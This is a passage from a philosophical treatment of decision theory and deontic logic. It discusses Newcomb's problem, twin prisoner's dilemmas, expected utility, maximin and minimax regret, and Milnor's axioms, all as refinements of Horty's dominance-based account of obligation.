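Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in each column, so it strictly dominates taking one. Expected utility gives the opposite answer if we use the probability of each forecast given the act. Schmidtz and Wright assume that the predictor is right 90% of the time and that money measures value:

- Taking only the second box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.
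- Taking both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

On this calculation, taking one box is better whenever the predictor has a probability above 0.5005 of being correct, which is barely better than chance.

We could also label the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Taking one box then yields $1 million if the predictor is right and nothing if it is wrong, while taking both yields $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither act dominates. The two tables describe the same situation, but their columns are independent of the act in different senses. The predictor is right 90% of the time whichever act you choose, so whether it is right is probabilistically independent of your act. It is not causally independent, because once the forecast is made, your choice determines whether it was right. The forecast is causally but not probabilistically independent of your choice.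 The right table to use therefore depends on which kind of independence dominance reasoning requires.

Nozick first considered the view that dominance reasoning requires probabilistic independence between acts and states, and rejected it because of a case about an inherited disease. Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) prints Nozick's retelling. A man knows that his father is either S, who died of a painful genetic disease, or T, who did not have the gene. Anyone who inherits the gene from S also inherits a tendency towards scholarly behaviour. The man would be slightly happier as an academic than as a baseball player, whether or not he has the disease, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S is his father. He might therefore decide to play baseball to make the disease less likely. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", because nothing the man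 does now can change who his father is. Nozick concludes that what matters is whether the act influences the state, and that dominance therefore supports taking both boxes.

Nozick admitted a weakness in the disease case in a note to the 1969 essay. The man's preference for academic life already seems to be as good a sign of the gene as his choice. If he knows what he prefers, playing baseball should not reassure him, even by the reasoning that Nozick calls wild. Someone who takes only the second box could therefore agree with Nozick about the disease and still disagree about the boxes, where the choice itself is still evidence of what the second box contains. Nozick also warned against settling a hard case by finding a similar but easier one, because whatever makes it easier might also change the right answer.

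People who take one box point out that they usually end up with $1 million, while people who take both usually end up with $1,000. Those who take both generally accept this, but reply that the million was either there or not before anyone chose, and that taking the extra $1,000 did not remove it. Nozick imagines that the second box is transparent on the far side and that someone has been looking into it for a week. This does not seem to change the problem, yet the observer can see that you would be $1,000 better off taking both boxes, whatever the second one contains.

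The argument for taking both boxes can also be made as an expected utility calculation. Let q be the probability that the million is in the box, which is the same for both acts because neither can affect it. Taking one box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. Causal decision theory calculates expected utility this way, weighing outcomes by what an act would bring about and not by what it is evidence for. So dominance agrees with the causal calculation here, but conflicts with the one that treats the act as evidence.

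Of the first 148 letters from readers of Gardner's earlier column who tried to resolve the problem, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Most of the rest called the conditions impossible or inconsistent. Professional philosophers favoured both boxes by 39.0% to 31.2% in a 2020 survey cited in the online encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice did not affect the contents, and only the second if they could not rule out an effect. With these prizes, if there is more than a one in a thousand chance that the choice controls the contents, so that taking one box brings the million and taking both loses it, then taking one box has the higher expected value, even by causal reasoning. Some of the appeal of taking one box may therefore come from doubt about the story, since few people could be 99.9% sure that such a successful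 predictor had no way of responding to their choice. But this doesn't explain why some people who accept the story as told still take one box.

### Two people who think alike

Newcomb's problem can arise without a predictor. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) describes two people in separate rooms. Each may take $1,000 or decline it, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other declines. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each person does better by taking the $1,000 whatever the other does, but both do better if both decline than if both take it. Each also faces the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the other person's choice in place of the forecast.

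Lewis gets from one problem to the other by removing details that make no difference to the choice. The forecast need not come before the choice, as long as the agent cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a forecast at all, provided the million depends on some process that could be used to predict the choice. One such process is to put a replica of the agent in the same situation and see what the replica does. Another person facing the same choice is a rough replica, which may be good enough.

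Lewis measures how good the replica is by averaging the probability that the two people choose alike given that the agent takes the thousand and the probability that they choose alike given that the agent declines. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Declining has the higher expected utility, conditional on the act, when that average is above (1 + r)/2. If value is proportional to money, r is 0.001 and the threshold is again 0.5005.

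Lewis would still take the thousand, however alike the two people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating with a twin in such a case as "auspicious but not efficacious". Declining would be good news for the agent, because it suggests that the twin has declined too, but it would not make the twin decline. People who decline see the resemblance as a reason to do so, since their partners will probably have declined as well. Lewis thinks this disagreement is the same as the one over Newcomb's boxes. Since prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life, this makes the boxes harder to dismiss as too strange to matter.

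Horty's theory applies only if the replicas are imperfect. If the two people could not choose differently from each other, the cells in which one takes the money and the other declines would be empty, which the theory does not allow. Near-identical people meet this requirement because they can still choose differently, even if they rarely do.

The conflict also depends on each person counting only their own money. Horty gives each history a single value for everyone. If that value is the total the two people receive, taking the thousand adds $1,000 to the total and removes $1 million from it. Declining then strictly dominates taking the money, and the resemblance between the two people gives neither a reason to take it.

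## What expected utility adds to dominance

Expected utility adds a probability to each column of the decision table. We average the values in an act's row, weighting each value by the probability of its column, and choose an act with the highest average. Take the badly drained bed again, and let q be the probability that Omar waters it:

- Watering with care is worth 6q + 10(1 − q), or 10 − 4q.
- Watering in a hurry is worth 5q + 8(1 − q), or 8 − 3q.
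- Staying home is worth 10q.

Careful watering is best if q is below 5/7 (about 71%), and staying home is best above that. Hurried watering is never best. If Nora thinks Omar is as likely to water as not, the three acts are worth 8, 6.5 and 5, so she ought to water with care. She then also has a duty to see to it that at least six seedlings survive, a duty that did not follow from dominance alone.

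### Why the old duties survive

We can turn expected utility into a rule about obligation by keeping Horty's recipe and changing only how acts are ranked. In his recipe, an agent ought to see to it that A when every top-ranked act guarantees A. Under dominance, the top-ranked acts are the undominated ones.

Suppose another ranking contains no cycles and places each act strictly above the acts it dominates. If there are finitely many acts, at least one is on top. No top act is dominated, because the act that dominated it would rank higher. Every top act therefore guarantees whatever all the undominated acts guarantee, so the agent keeps all her dominance duties. She may also gain new ones, because a duty now requires a guarantee only from the top acts, and some undominated acts may not be among them.

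Expected utility meets this condition if every state has a positive probability and the probabilities are the same for every act. The dominating act then adds at least as much to the average in each column, and more in at least one. (The calculation that favours one box in Newcomb's problem breaks the second requirement.)

Bartha states the result more loosely, requiring only that the new ranking extend the dominance ordering, meaning that if L is never worse than K, L must rank at least as high as K. This allows ties, which can eliminate duties. A rule that ranked all acts as equal would extend the dominance ordering in this sense, but it would leave the agent with no duties except to see to what is already settled.

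Expected utility can produce such ties. Suppose Nora is certain that Omar will water the well-drained bed. Watering and staying home are then both worth 10, so she no longer has a duty to water, even though watering still dominates staying home. Bartha noticed the same kind of tie in maximin and fixed the problem there, but under the looser wording the problem returns for expected utility.

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, point out that standard expected utility theory does not satisfy admissibility, the requirement never to choose a dominated act. Lexicographic probabilities fix this by giving a person a ranked series of beliefs, with each later belief used only to break ties left by the earlier ones. Nora's first belief might be that Omar will certainly water, and her second that he will stay home. Her two acts tie at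 10 under the first belief, but watering is better by 10 to 0 under the second. As long as every state has a positive probability somewhere in the series, a dominated act can never rank first.

The restriction to finitely many acts matters as well. Suppose a player names any whole number and may also tick a box, while another person chooses heads or tails. On heads, she wins her number in dollars. On tails, she wins $1 if she ticked the box and nothing if she didn't. Whatever number she names, ticking the box dominates leaving it blank, and under Horty's general clause she has a duty to tick it.

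If we rank her acts by expected utility instead, with heads and tails equally likely, the same clause no longer gives her this duty. Naming 10 with a tick is worth $5.50, but naming 12 without a tick is worth $6. The third condition of the clause fails because every act that includes a tick is worse than some act without one, even though leaving the box blank never benefits her.

### Acts that no belief supports

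Expected utility can also reject an act that dominance permits, even if we know nothing about the probabilities:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 3 | 0 |
| Act B | 0 | 3 |
| Act C | 1 | 1 |

None of these acts dominates another. But if p is the probability of state 1, A has an expected utility of 3p and B has 3(1 − p), and the larger of these is always at least 1.5. C has only 1, so no belief about the states gives it the highest expected utility, which means it is never a best reply.

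C is also worse than tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B. The coin toss gives the agent 1.5 on average in each state, which is more than C gives in either. Game theorists call such a plan a mixture of A and B, and say that it strictly dominates C.

Pearce (1984) proved in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* that these two defects always go together when there are finitely many acts and states. Some mixture strictly dominates an act exactly when the act is not a best reply to any belief. The note *Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends the theorem to certain infinite sets of acts, called compact sets, such as running a sprinkler for any length of time from zero to sixty minutes, inclusive. If there are several other agents, the theorem must allow beliefs that link their moves, such as the belief that Omar and a third neighbour will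 either both come or both stay away.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If a mixture of A and B is better than C in every state, it has a higher expected utility than C under every belief. The mixture's expected utility is an average of those of A and B, so under each belief at least one of them must also have a higher expected utility than C.

We can see the other half by plotting each act as a point on a graph, with its value in state 1 on the horizontal axis and its value in state 2 on the vertical axis. The mixtures of A and B lie on the straight line between them. C lies below that line, so some mixtures are better than C in both states. If C were worth 2 in each state, it would lie above the line, and we could draw a line through C with A and B both below it. The slope of such a line gives a belief under which C is best. One such belief is that the two states are equally likely,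 which makes C worth 2 and A and B worth 1.5 each.

On Horty's definition, an agent with a coin has no dominance duty not to choose C. Tossing the coin may leave her with 0, which is worse than the 1 that C guarantees, so the toss does not dominate C. It does so only if we value the toss by its average result, which already assumes expected utility.

Whether C is dominated also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose the numbers in the table are dollars, and the agent dislikes risk, so that the utility of an amount is its square root. The coin toss now has an expected utility of about 0.87 in each state, which is less than the 1 she gets from C. C is then the best choice if she believes the states are equally likely. Gafarov and Salcedo (2014), in *Ordinal dominance and risk aversion*, report a general result of this kind. However players rank the outcomes, there are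 utilities consistent with those rankings for which repeatedly eliminating acts dominated by mixtures leaves the same acts as repeatedly eliminating only those dominated by pure acts. Ordinary dominance needs only the rankings, so we can apply it when we can say that one outcome is better than another but not by how much.

In a finite table, an act is strictly dominated by another act or a mixture of acts exactly when it is not a best reply to any belief about the states. It is dominated in the ordinary sense exactly when it is not a best reply to any belief that gives every state a positive probability. Staying home from the well-drained bed is dominated but not strictly dominated. It is a best reply for Nora if she is certain that Omar will water, but if she has any doubt, watering is better.

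Pearce therefore expects more of players known to be "cautious" than of players known only to be "rational". Asheim and Dufwenberg note that without this caution, a dominated act can be rationalizable, which roughly means that it is a best reply to a belief under which the other players also choose best replies. Staying home is such an act, because watering is a best reply for Omar whatever he believes about Nora.

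The connection between dominance and best replies extends beyond games. In *Dominance and Optimality*, Cheng and Börgers (2023) study dominance among strategies, experiments and monetary gambles in one framework, where one choice dominates another if it has a higher expected utility across a range of situations. They prove that, under certain assumptions, every undominated choice is optimal in at least one situation. When those assumptions hold, there is always some belief that would justify an undominated act, but it need not be one that the agent holds or should hold.

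### Ten miners

Dominance seems to permit too much in the miners' puzzle, which Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane discussed in 2010 and Cignarale retells in *From Actions to Obligations* (2026). Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten live. If they block the other one, all ten die. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and kills only the miner lowest down.

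| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

No act dominates another, so dominance permits all three. But almost everyone would say the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, because saving a tenth life is hardly worth risking the other nine.

Expected utility gives this answer for a wide range of beliefs. If p is the probability that the miners are in A, blocking A saves 10p miners on average, blocking B saves 10(1 − p), and blocking neither saves 9. Expected utility therefore requires the rescuers to block neither shaft if p is between 0.1 and 0.9. If they are more than 90% sure that the miners are in A, they ought to block A. Even then, some people would prefer to save nine for certain.

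Blocking neither shaft is not best in either column, so it would be excluded if the rescuers considered only acts that might turn out best. It is still a best reply to some beliefs about the miners' location, because it saves nine miners, while tossing a coin to choose a shaft would save five on average wherever the miners are. If blocking neither saved only four, the coin toss would strictly dominate it, and it would not be a best reply to any belief about their location.

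The miners are already in one of the shafts, so the columns here are not states in Horty's sense. Under Horty's original rule, only the shaft they are actually in counts at the moment of choice. If that is A, blocking A saves ten and dominates both alternatives, so the rescuers have a duty to block A, though they have no way of knowing this. The verdict that all three acts are permitted comes from applying dominance to what the rescuers consider possible.

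The example also shows that we cannot always reason about duties by cases. The rescuers ought to block A if they learn that the miners are in A, and B if they learn that the miners are in B, but it does not follow that they ought to block one of the shafts now. Savage's businessman could reason by cases because he would do the same thing in either case. "Blocking one of the shafts" covers two different acts, and which of them saves lives depends on where the miners are. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso 2025) draws on Kolodny and MacFarlane for the idea that "ought" is essentially relative to a body of information. On that view, a rescuer who says "we ought to block neither" is not mistaken merely because someone with a map of the tunnels could have done better.

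Horty's recipe still has an odd consequence when acts are ranked by expected utility. Under the recipe, agents ought to see to it that whatever all their top-ranked acts guarantee comes about. Here the only top-ranked act is blocking neither shaft, which guarantees that one miner drowns, so the rescuers ought to see to it that a miner drowns. We can accept that they ought to choose an act with this result, but it is strange to call the death itself a duty.

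### Logics of obligation with probabilities

Several logicians have built expected utility into the definition of obligation itself, and they disagree about where the probabilities should come from.

Bartha uses only the chances of gaming devices, but these are enough to determine what a gambler who tosses her own coin ought to do. Declining leaves her with $5. If the prize is $12, gambling is worth $6 on average, so she ought to gamble. If it is $8, gambling is worth $4, so she ought to decline. Dominance gives her no duty in either case.

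Bartha also wants to allow for later events whose chances are unknown. Suppose an agent can keep $5 or gamble on a fair coin. A win is worth at least 9 and a loss at least 2, but their exact values depend on what happens afterwards. Gambling is then worth at least 5.5, more than the $5 she could keep, so she ought to gamble. Bartha calls this a dominating expectation. One act ranks at least as high as another if its lowest possible expected utility is at least as high as the other's highest. If the ranges overlap, the rule may leave the acts unranked.

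The formula Bartha gives for this comparison omits the probabilities of the states. That makes no difference with a fair coin, because heads and tails are equally likely. But if the coin lands heads only one time in ten, gambling could be worth as little as 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.7. The formula still requires gambling, because 9 + 2 is more than 5 + 5. The idea is sound, but the formula should include those probabilities. It also covers only an agent acting alone, so Nora cannot use it to decide what to do about Omar.

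In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen base an agent's duty on her own beliefs. She ought to see to whatever follows from every act that maximizes expected utility given those beliefs. Their example comes from the 1982 film *The Verdict*. An anesthesiologist must decide whether to give a patient an anesthetic that is safe on an empty stomach but deadly after a recent meal. Because of a mistake in the patient's chart, she doesn't know that he ate an hour before he was admitted, and he dies after she gives him the anesthetic.

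In the model, giving the anesthetic safely is worth 1, withholding it is worth 0 and the patient's death is worth −1. The anesthesiologist is 90% confident that the patient's stomach is empty, so giving the anesthetic has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0 for withholding it. She therefore has a belief-based duty to give it. Horty's original rule requires her to withhold it, because the patient has in fact eaten. The belief-based duty explains why we might excuse her, and she can know that she has this duty.

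These values are hard to accept, though, because they imply that she ought to give the anesthetic whenever she is more than 50% sure that it won't kill the patient. If the death counted as −1,000 instead, she would need to be about 99.9% sure, and at 90% she would have a duty to withhold it. The example is only meant to illustrate the logic, but it shows how much a duty based on expected utility depends on values that dominance doesn't require.

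In a variation from the same paper, dominance and the belief-based rule conflict. Giving the anesthetic is now worth 2 if the patient's stomach is empty and withholding it is worth 1, while both are worth 0 if the patient has eaten. Dominance therefore favors giving it, since doing so is never worse and may be better. But the anesthesiologist's beliefs now depend on what she does. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the stomach is empty given that she gives the anesthetic, and a 90% chance given that she withholds it. The expected value of giving it is therefore 0.2 and that of withholding it is 0.9, so the belief-based rule requires her to withhold it.

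Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use this case to show that their belief-based duties can conflict with duties based on dominance. The case also seems to be a reason to change the rule. The patient either ate or didn't eat hours ago, and her decision cannot change what is in his stomach. If she used the same probability p for both acts, supplying the anesthetic would be worth 2p and withholding it p, so the conflict would disappear. A rule meant to strengthen dominance must restrict beliefs in this way, or it loses the duties that the preservation result protects.

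Cignarale's logic assigns each possible situation a number for how desirable it is. It gives equal weight to every situation the agent considers possible after an act, and uses neither chances nor personal degrees of belief. An agent ought to perform an act, under a given condition, if the act brings about that condition and no alternative has a higher average desirability. In the miners' case, blocking either shaft averages 5 and blocking neither averages 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

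With equal weights, the duty depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose shaft A has one gallery where the miners could be, shaft B has nineteen, and we count each gallery as a separate possibility. B then has a weight of 95%, and blocking it saves 9.5 miners on average. The rescuers ought to block B, although they may have learned nothing about where the miners went. Cignarale plans to add explicit probabilities, which would solve this problem, but we would then have to say where the probabilities come from.

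Ties also work differently in this logic. If leaving both shafts open were impossible, blocking A and blocking B would tie at 5. Cignarale's rule would then make each of them obligatory, although the rescuers cannot do both, so its "ought" would mean little more than "may". Under Horty's recipe, the rescuers would have a duty to block one shaft or the other, which seems better.

Cignarale's second example involves what one person knows about another's beliefs. Alice must choose between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works, but has no effect on patients with a certain allergy. The second works 40% of the time, whether or not the patient has the allergy. Alice does not know whether the patient has it, so she values the first drug at 50 and the second at 40, and ought to give the first. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Bethany told her, Alice would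 value the first drug at 0 and ought to give the second, so Bethany apparently ought to tell her.

But the averages alone do not establish Bethany's duty. In the logic, Alice can give either drug whether or not Bethany speaks, and Bethany gives the two possibilities equal weight, so speaking and keeping quiet both average 20 for her. Cignarale distinguishes them by adding the condition that Alice ends up knowing about the allergy and ought to give the second drug. To derive the duty from expected utility, Bethany would also have to believe that Alice will probably do what she ought to do. The logic also leaves out simultaneous choices, so it does not cover the case of Nora and Omar as it stands.

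### The driver at the traffic lights

Adding probabilities can also restore the duty of McNamara's driver to keep her appointment, even though someone might run a red light and kill her. Suppose keeping it is worth 1, staying home is worth 0, and dying on the way is worth −1,000,000. Driving then has the higher expected utility if her chance of being killed is below about one in a million.

The driver needs to know only that the chance is below the threshold, not the exact figure that McNamara says drivers lack. Similarly, the rescuers need to know only that the probability of the miners being in each shaft is between 0.1 and 0.9. This suggests a rule between dominance and expected utility. The agent settles on a range of probabilities she can defend. Each probability in that range makes some act or acts best, and she ought to see to whatever all of those acts guarantee.

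If Nora's range for the probability that Omar waters the badly drained bed is 40% to 60%, she ought to water with care. If it is 60% to 80%, she may also stay home, because the range includes the point where the two acts tie. If she can rule out no probability, then by Pearce's theorem she may choose any act that no mixture of acts strictly dominates. The rule then comes close to ordinary dominance, although it still lets Nora stay home from the well-drained bed and still forbids act C.

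Horty's distrust of probabilities for other people's choices is more convincing in Omar's case than in the traffic case. Nora may have no good evidence about what one neighbour will do on one evening, but thousands of drivers approach red lights every day, and we can count how many fail to stop. The traffic case is therefore a strong objection to using dominance wherever such records exist, but it leaves open what to do without them.

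### What an observer can check

A rule based on beliefs makes it harder for others to tell whether an agent has done her duty. Suppose Nora stays home from the badly drained bed. Under expected utility, she did her duty if she thought Omar was more than about 71% likely to come, and failed if she thought he was less likely. A neighbour who knows every number in the table but not what Nora believed cannot tell which. Under dominance, the neighbour can tell from the table that she was free to stay home, and that she would have broken a duty by watering in a hurry.

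The best-reply theorems show which acts an agent can defend by claiming a suitable belief. If she may claim any belief, the neighbour can fault only acts that some act or mixture strictly dominates. He could fault act C, which dominance permits, but not Nora's staying home from the well-drained bed, which dominance forbids, because she could say she had been certain Omar would water it. If he insists that she should not have excluded any possibility, he can fault her for staying home too. He still cannot fault her for either of her undominated acts at the badly drained bed, although on most evenings expected utility forbids one of them.

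All this assumes the neighbour knows what Nora values. If he doesn't, she can explain even more of her behaviour by pointing to an unusual preference.

A natural response is to judge agents by the beliefs their evidence supports. That works fairly well for the anesthesiologist, because an investigator can read the same chart and ask what a careful doctor would have concluded from it. It works less well for Nora, whose view of Omar may rest on years of small impressions that nobody wrote down. If other people must be able to enforce her duty, they can agree beforehand on a range of probabilities for what Omar will do, or limit her duties to those that dominance supports.

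## What minimax and minimax regret add to dominance

If nobody can defend any probabilities for Omar's moves, Nora cannot use expected utility to choose among her undominated acts. She can instead use either of two rules that require only the numbers in the decision table. Under maximin, she chooses the act whose worst outcome is best. Under minimax regret, she calculates how far each act falls short of the best act in each state, then chooses the act whose largest shortfall is smallest.

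According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, Abraham Wald adapted maximin from John von Neumann's game theory by treating uncertainty as a player, Nature, who works against the decision maker. Statisticians often count losses instead of gains, so they minimize the largest loss and call the rule minimax. Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. John Rawls's maximin principle of fairness concerns how a society shares its goods. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls calls this principle and the rule for uncertain choices "two very different things".

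### One table, two answers

Suppose Nora can soak a new bed, water it well, water it lightly, or cover it with a damp sheet that keeps Omar's water off. The values in the first two columns come from an example by Gulko and Leung (2015), in *Maximin Safety*:

| | Omar waters | Omar stays home | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soak the bed | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Water it well | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
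| Water it lightly | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Cover it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Compared with any other act, each of the four does better in one column and worse in the other, so all four are undominated. Dominance requires only that at least one seedling survives, which all four acts guarantee.

Maximin compares the worst result of each act. By this rule Nora should cover the bed, which saves four seedlings whatever Omar does. To find the regrets, we take the best result in each column, 4 and 9, and subtract what each act yields. Watering well has a regret of 2 in both columns. Covering the bed has a regret of 0 if Omar waters and 5 if he stays home. By minimax regret, Nora should therefore water well.

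Covering the bed is a best reply if Nora thinks Omar is more than two-thirds likely to water, but no belief about Omar makes watering well a best reply. If Nora soaked the bed with a probability of 45% and otherwise watered it lightly, she would save an average of 2.1 seedlings if Omar waters and 7.35 if he stays home, compared with 2 and 7 for watering well. Minimax regret would itself favour a lottery if we measured regret by averages, because soaking the bed with a probability of 40% and otherwise watering lightly lowers the average shortfall to 1.8 whether or not Omar waters.

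The two rules don't always disagree. In the miners' case, both require the rescuers to block neither shaft.

### When the worst results tie

Maximin can fail to rule out a dominated act. Bartha, in *Decisions in Branching Time*, describes a "kid-friendly" version of the Gambler in which gambling pays $10 on heads and $5 on tails, while declining pays $5 either way. Gambling dominates declining, but the worst result of each is $5, so maximin ranks them equally. If duties come from what all the top-ranked acts guarantee, the agent loses her duty to gamble.

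Minimax regret gives the right answer here, because gambling has no regret and declining has a regret of $5 on heads. But it can fail in the same way when there is a third act. Suppose the agent can also take a bet that loses $10 on heads and wins $20 on tails. Gambling and declining now each have a regret of $15 on tails, and the new bet has a regret of $20 on heads. Gambling and declining therefore tie for the lowest maximum regret, although gambling still dominates declining.

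Bartha's repair uses dominance wherever it applies and compares worst results only when neither act is at least as good as the other in every state. In the kid-friendly game, gambling ranks higher by dominance. In the original Gambler, neither act dominates, so the ranking depends on the worst results, and the agent ought to keep her $5. Bartha derives duties from this ranking using Horty's general clause, so the player in the number game still ought to name a number above 1,000.

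The older repair is lexical maximin, or leximin. It compares the worst results first, then the second worst, and so on until they differ. In the kid-friendly game, the worst results tie at 5, but the second-worst result is 10 for gambling and 5 for the alternative, so leximin ranks gambling higher. Leximin also settles cases that Bartha's rule leaves tied. Suppose one bet pays $5 on heads and $1,000 on tails, and another pays $6 on heads and $5 on tails. Neither dominates and both pay $5 at worst, so Bartha's rule ranks them equally. Leximin ranks the first higher because its second-worst result is $1,000 rather than $6.

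Bartha prefers his own version because some forms of leximin still allow dominated acts, and those that don't are defined only for finite cases. Contrary to his claim, his maximin ought does not preserve every dominance duty. In a simple counterexample, someone has hidden a coin under a cup, and a player must choose one of four free bets: $2 on heads, $1 on heads, $2 on tails or $1 on tails. Each $2 bet dominates the $1 bet on the same side, so the player ought to take one of the $2 bets.

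On Bartha's definition, the player has no such duty. The duty would require an act that outranks "$1 on heads", and every act ranked at least as high as that one would have to be a $2 bet. Only "$2 on heads" outranks "$1 on heads", but "$1 on tails" ranks equal with "$2 on heads", because neither dominates the other and both may win nothing. So the player ought not to take $1 on heads, and ought not to take $1 on tails, but has no duty to avoid both. With finitely many acts, we can fix this by returning to the simpler rule that she ought to see to whatever is guaranteed by every act that no other act outranks.

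### Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin at the same moment. The first player wins $1 from the second if the sides match and loses $1 if they don't:

| | Second player shows heads | Second player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| First player shows heads | 1 | −1 |
| First player shows tails | −1 | 1 |

This is a zero-sum game, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. Neither of the first player's acts dominates the other, so both are optimal by the chapter's own definition, although Bartha writes that neither is. Dominance therefore gives her no duty to show either side. Maximin doesn't help, since she may lose $1 with either act.

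A mixed strategy lets her choose at random with fixed probabilities. If she shows heads with probability p, she wins 2p − 1 on average when the other player shows heads, and 1 − 2p when he shows tails. One of these is negative unless p is 1/2, so showing heads half the time gives her the best guaranteed expectation, 0. Bartha gives this expectation as 1/2, but 1/2 is the probability of showing heads.

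Von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-person zero-sum game, one player has a mixed strategy that guarantees her at least a certain average payoff, and the other has a mixed strategy that prevents her from averaging more. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

Mixing can also change a duty that maximin gives. In another of Bartha's zero-sum games, the first player's winnings are:

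| | Opponent's first act | Opponent's second act |
|---|---|---|
| First act | 2 | 0 |
| Second act | 1 | 5 |

Without mixing, maximin requires the agent to choose the second act, which guarantees her 1. If she can mix, she ought instead to choose the first act two-thirds of the time and the second a third of the time, which gives her 5/3 on average whatever the opponent does.

The guarantee holds only on average. A player who mixes in Matching Pennies can still lose $1 in a single round, so maximin gives her no reason to mix if it ranks options by their worst actual outcome. The rule recommends mixing only if it uses expected utility for her own coin flip but assigns no probabilities to her opponent's choice.

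If she tosses a coin before deciding which side to show, she then faces the original table, which gives her no reason to follow the toss. Bartha avoids this by counting each mixture as a separate act, available at the same time as the others. The agent then ought to choose the mixture with the highest minimum expectation. But because this rule ranks mixtures only by their minimum expectation, the tie in the kid-friendly game returns and the agent again has no duty to gamble.

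A duty to mix is also hard for others to check. An observer who sees a player show heads cannot tell whether she chose at random or always shows heads, and if he could predict her next move, her opponent could too.

### Milnor's axioms

A more systematic way to compare the rules is by the general principles each one satisfies. Milnor (1951) took this approach in the memorandum *Games Against Nature*, which was published in 1954. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Leonid Hurwicz had already characterized a rule this way, using axioms he credited to Herman Chernoff.

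Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, set out the seven axioms that Milnor used for maximin:

- Ordering: the rule can compare any two acts, and its rankings are transitive, so if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- Symmetry: relabelling the acts or states changes nothing.
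- Domination: an act that is better in every state ranks higher.
- Continuity: if A ranks at least as high as B in a series of tables whose values approach those of a final table, it does so in the final table too.
- Row adjunction: adding another act does not change how the existing acts compare.
- Column duplication: splitting a state into two with identical results changes nothing.
- Convexity: if two acts tie, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either.

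Maximin is the only rule that satisfies all seven. Milnor first uses row adjunction and symmetry to show that the order of an act's results doesn't matter. Column duplication and domination then show that only its best and worst results matter. Finally, convexity eliminates the best result. For example, two acts worth (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) in three states tie, so a coin toss between them, worth (5, 5, 0) on average, ranks at least as high as either. So when the worst result is 0, a best result of 5 is at least as good as a best result of 10. We can repeat the argument with 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. By continuity, an act that may yield 10 is no better than one that always yields 0.

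Few people would accept that conclusion about a free lottery ticket. Together with the other axioms, convexity makes every result except the worst irrelevant, even though it looks harmless.

Minimax regret violates row adjunction but satisfies a weaker version, on which adding an act doesn't change how the existing acts rank as long as, in every state, some existing act is at least as good as the new one. In return, it satisfies a principle that maximin violates, that adding the same amount to every act's result in one state doesn't change the ranking. Suppose one act is worth 0 or 20, depending on the state, and another is worth 1 or 10. Maximin selects the second, because its worst result is better. If the agent gets an extra 15 in the first state whatever she does, the first act is worth 15 or 20 and the second 16 or 10, so maximin selects the first. It is strange for a bonus she can't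 influence to change what she ought to do.

Milnor's domination axiom covers only acts that are better in every state, so maximin can satisfy it and still tie in the kid-friendly game. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replaces it with ordinary dominance and proves that no rule can then satisfy all the other principles in the proof. The proof uses this table, in which the third state is a copy of the second as far as acts 1 and 2 are concerned:

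| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Act 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Act 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With only acts 1 and 2 and the first two states, the acts are mirror images, so by symmetry they tie. By column duplication they still tie after we add state 3, and by row adjunction they still tie after we add act 3. Acts 2 and 3 also tie, because swapping states 1 and 3 turns one into the other. By transitivity, acts 1 and 3 must then tie, which contradicts dominance because act 3 dominates act 1.

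The rules avoid the contradiction by violating different conditions. Maximin and minimax regret violate dominance because they rank all three acts as equal. Leximin violates column duplication because the copied column gives act 1 a second bad result, which puts act 2 ahead. Bartha's ranking violates transitivity because it ties act 1 with act 2 and act 2 with act 3, but places act 3 above act 1.

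| Principle | Maximin | Minimax regret | Leximin | Bartha's maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An act that is better in every state ranks higher | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An act that dominates another ranks higher | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rankings are transitive | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Adding an act changes nothing | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Splitting a state changes nothing | yes | yes | no | yes |
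| Adding an amount to one whole column changes nothing | no | yes | no | no |

Giving every state equal weight also violates column duplication, as the miners' galleries showed. Critics consider this a decisive objection to equal weights. Gustafsson replies that the objection would also rule out every plausible rival. Dominance on its own avoids the contradiction because it doesn't rank acts 1 and 2 at all, so there is no tie for the proof to rely on. However, dominance often gives no guidance on which act to choose.

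### What caution costs

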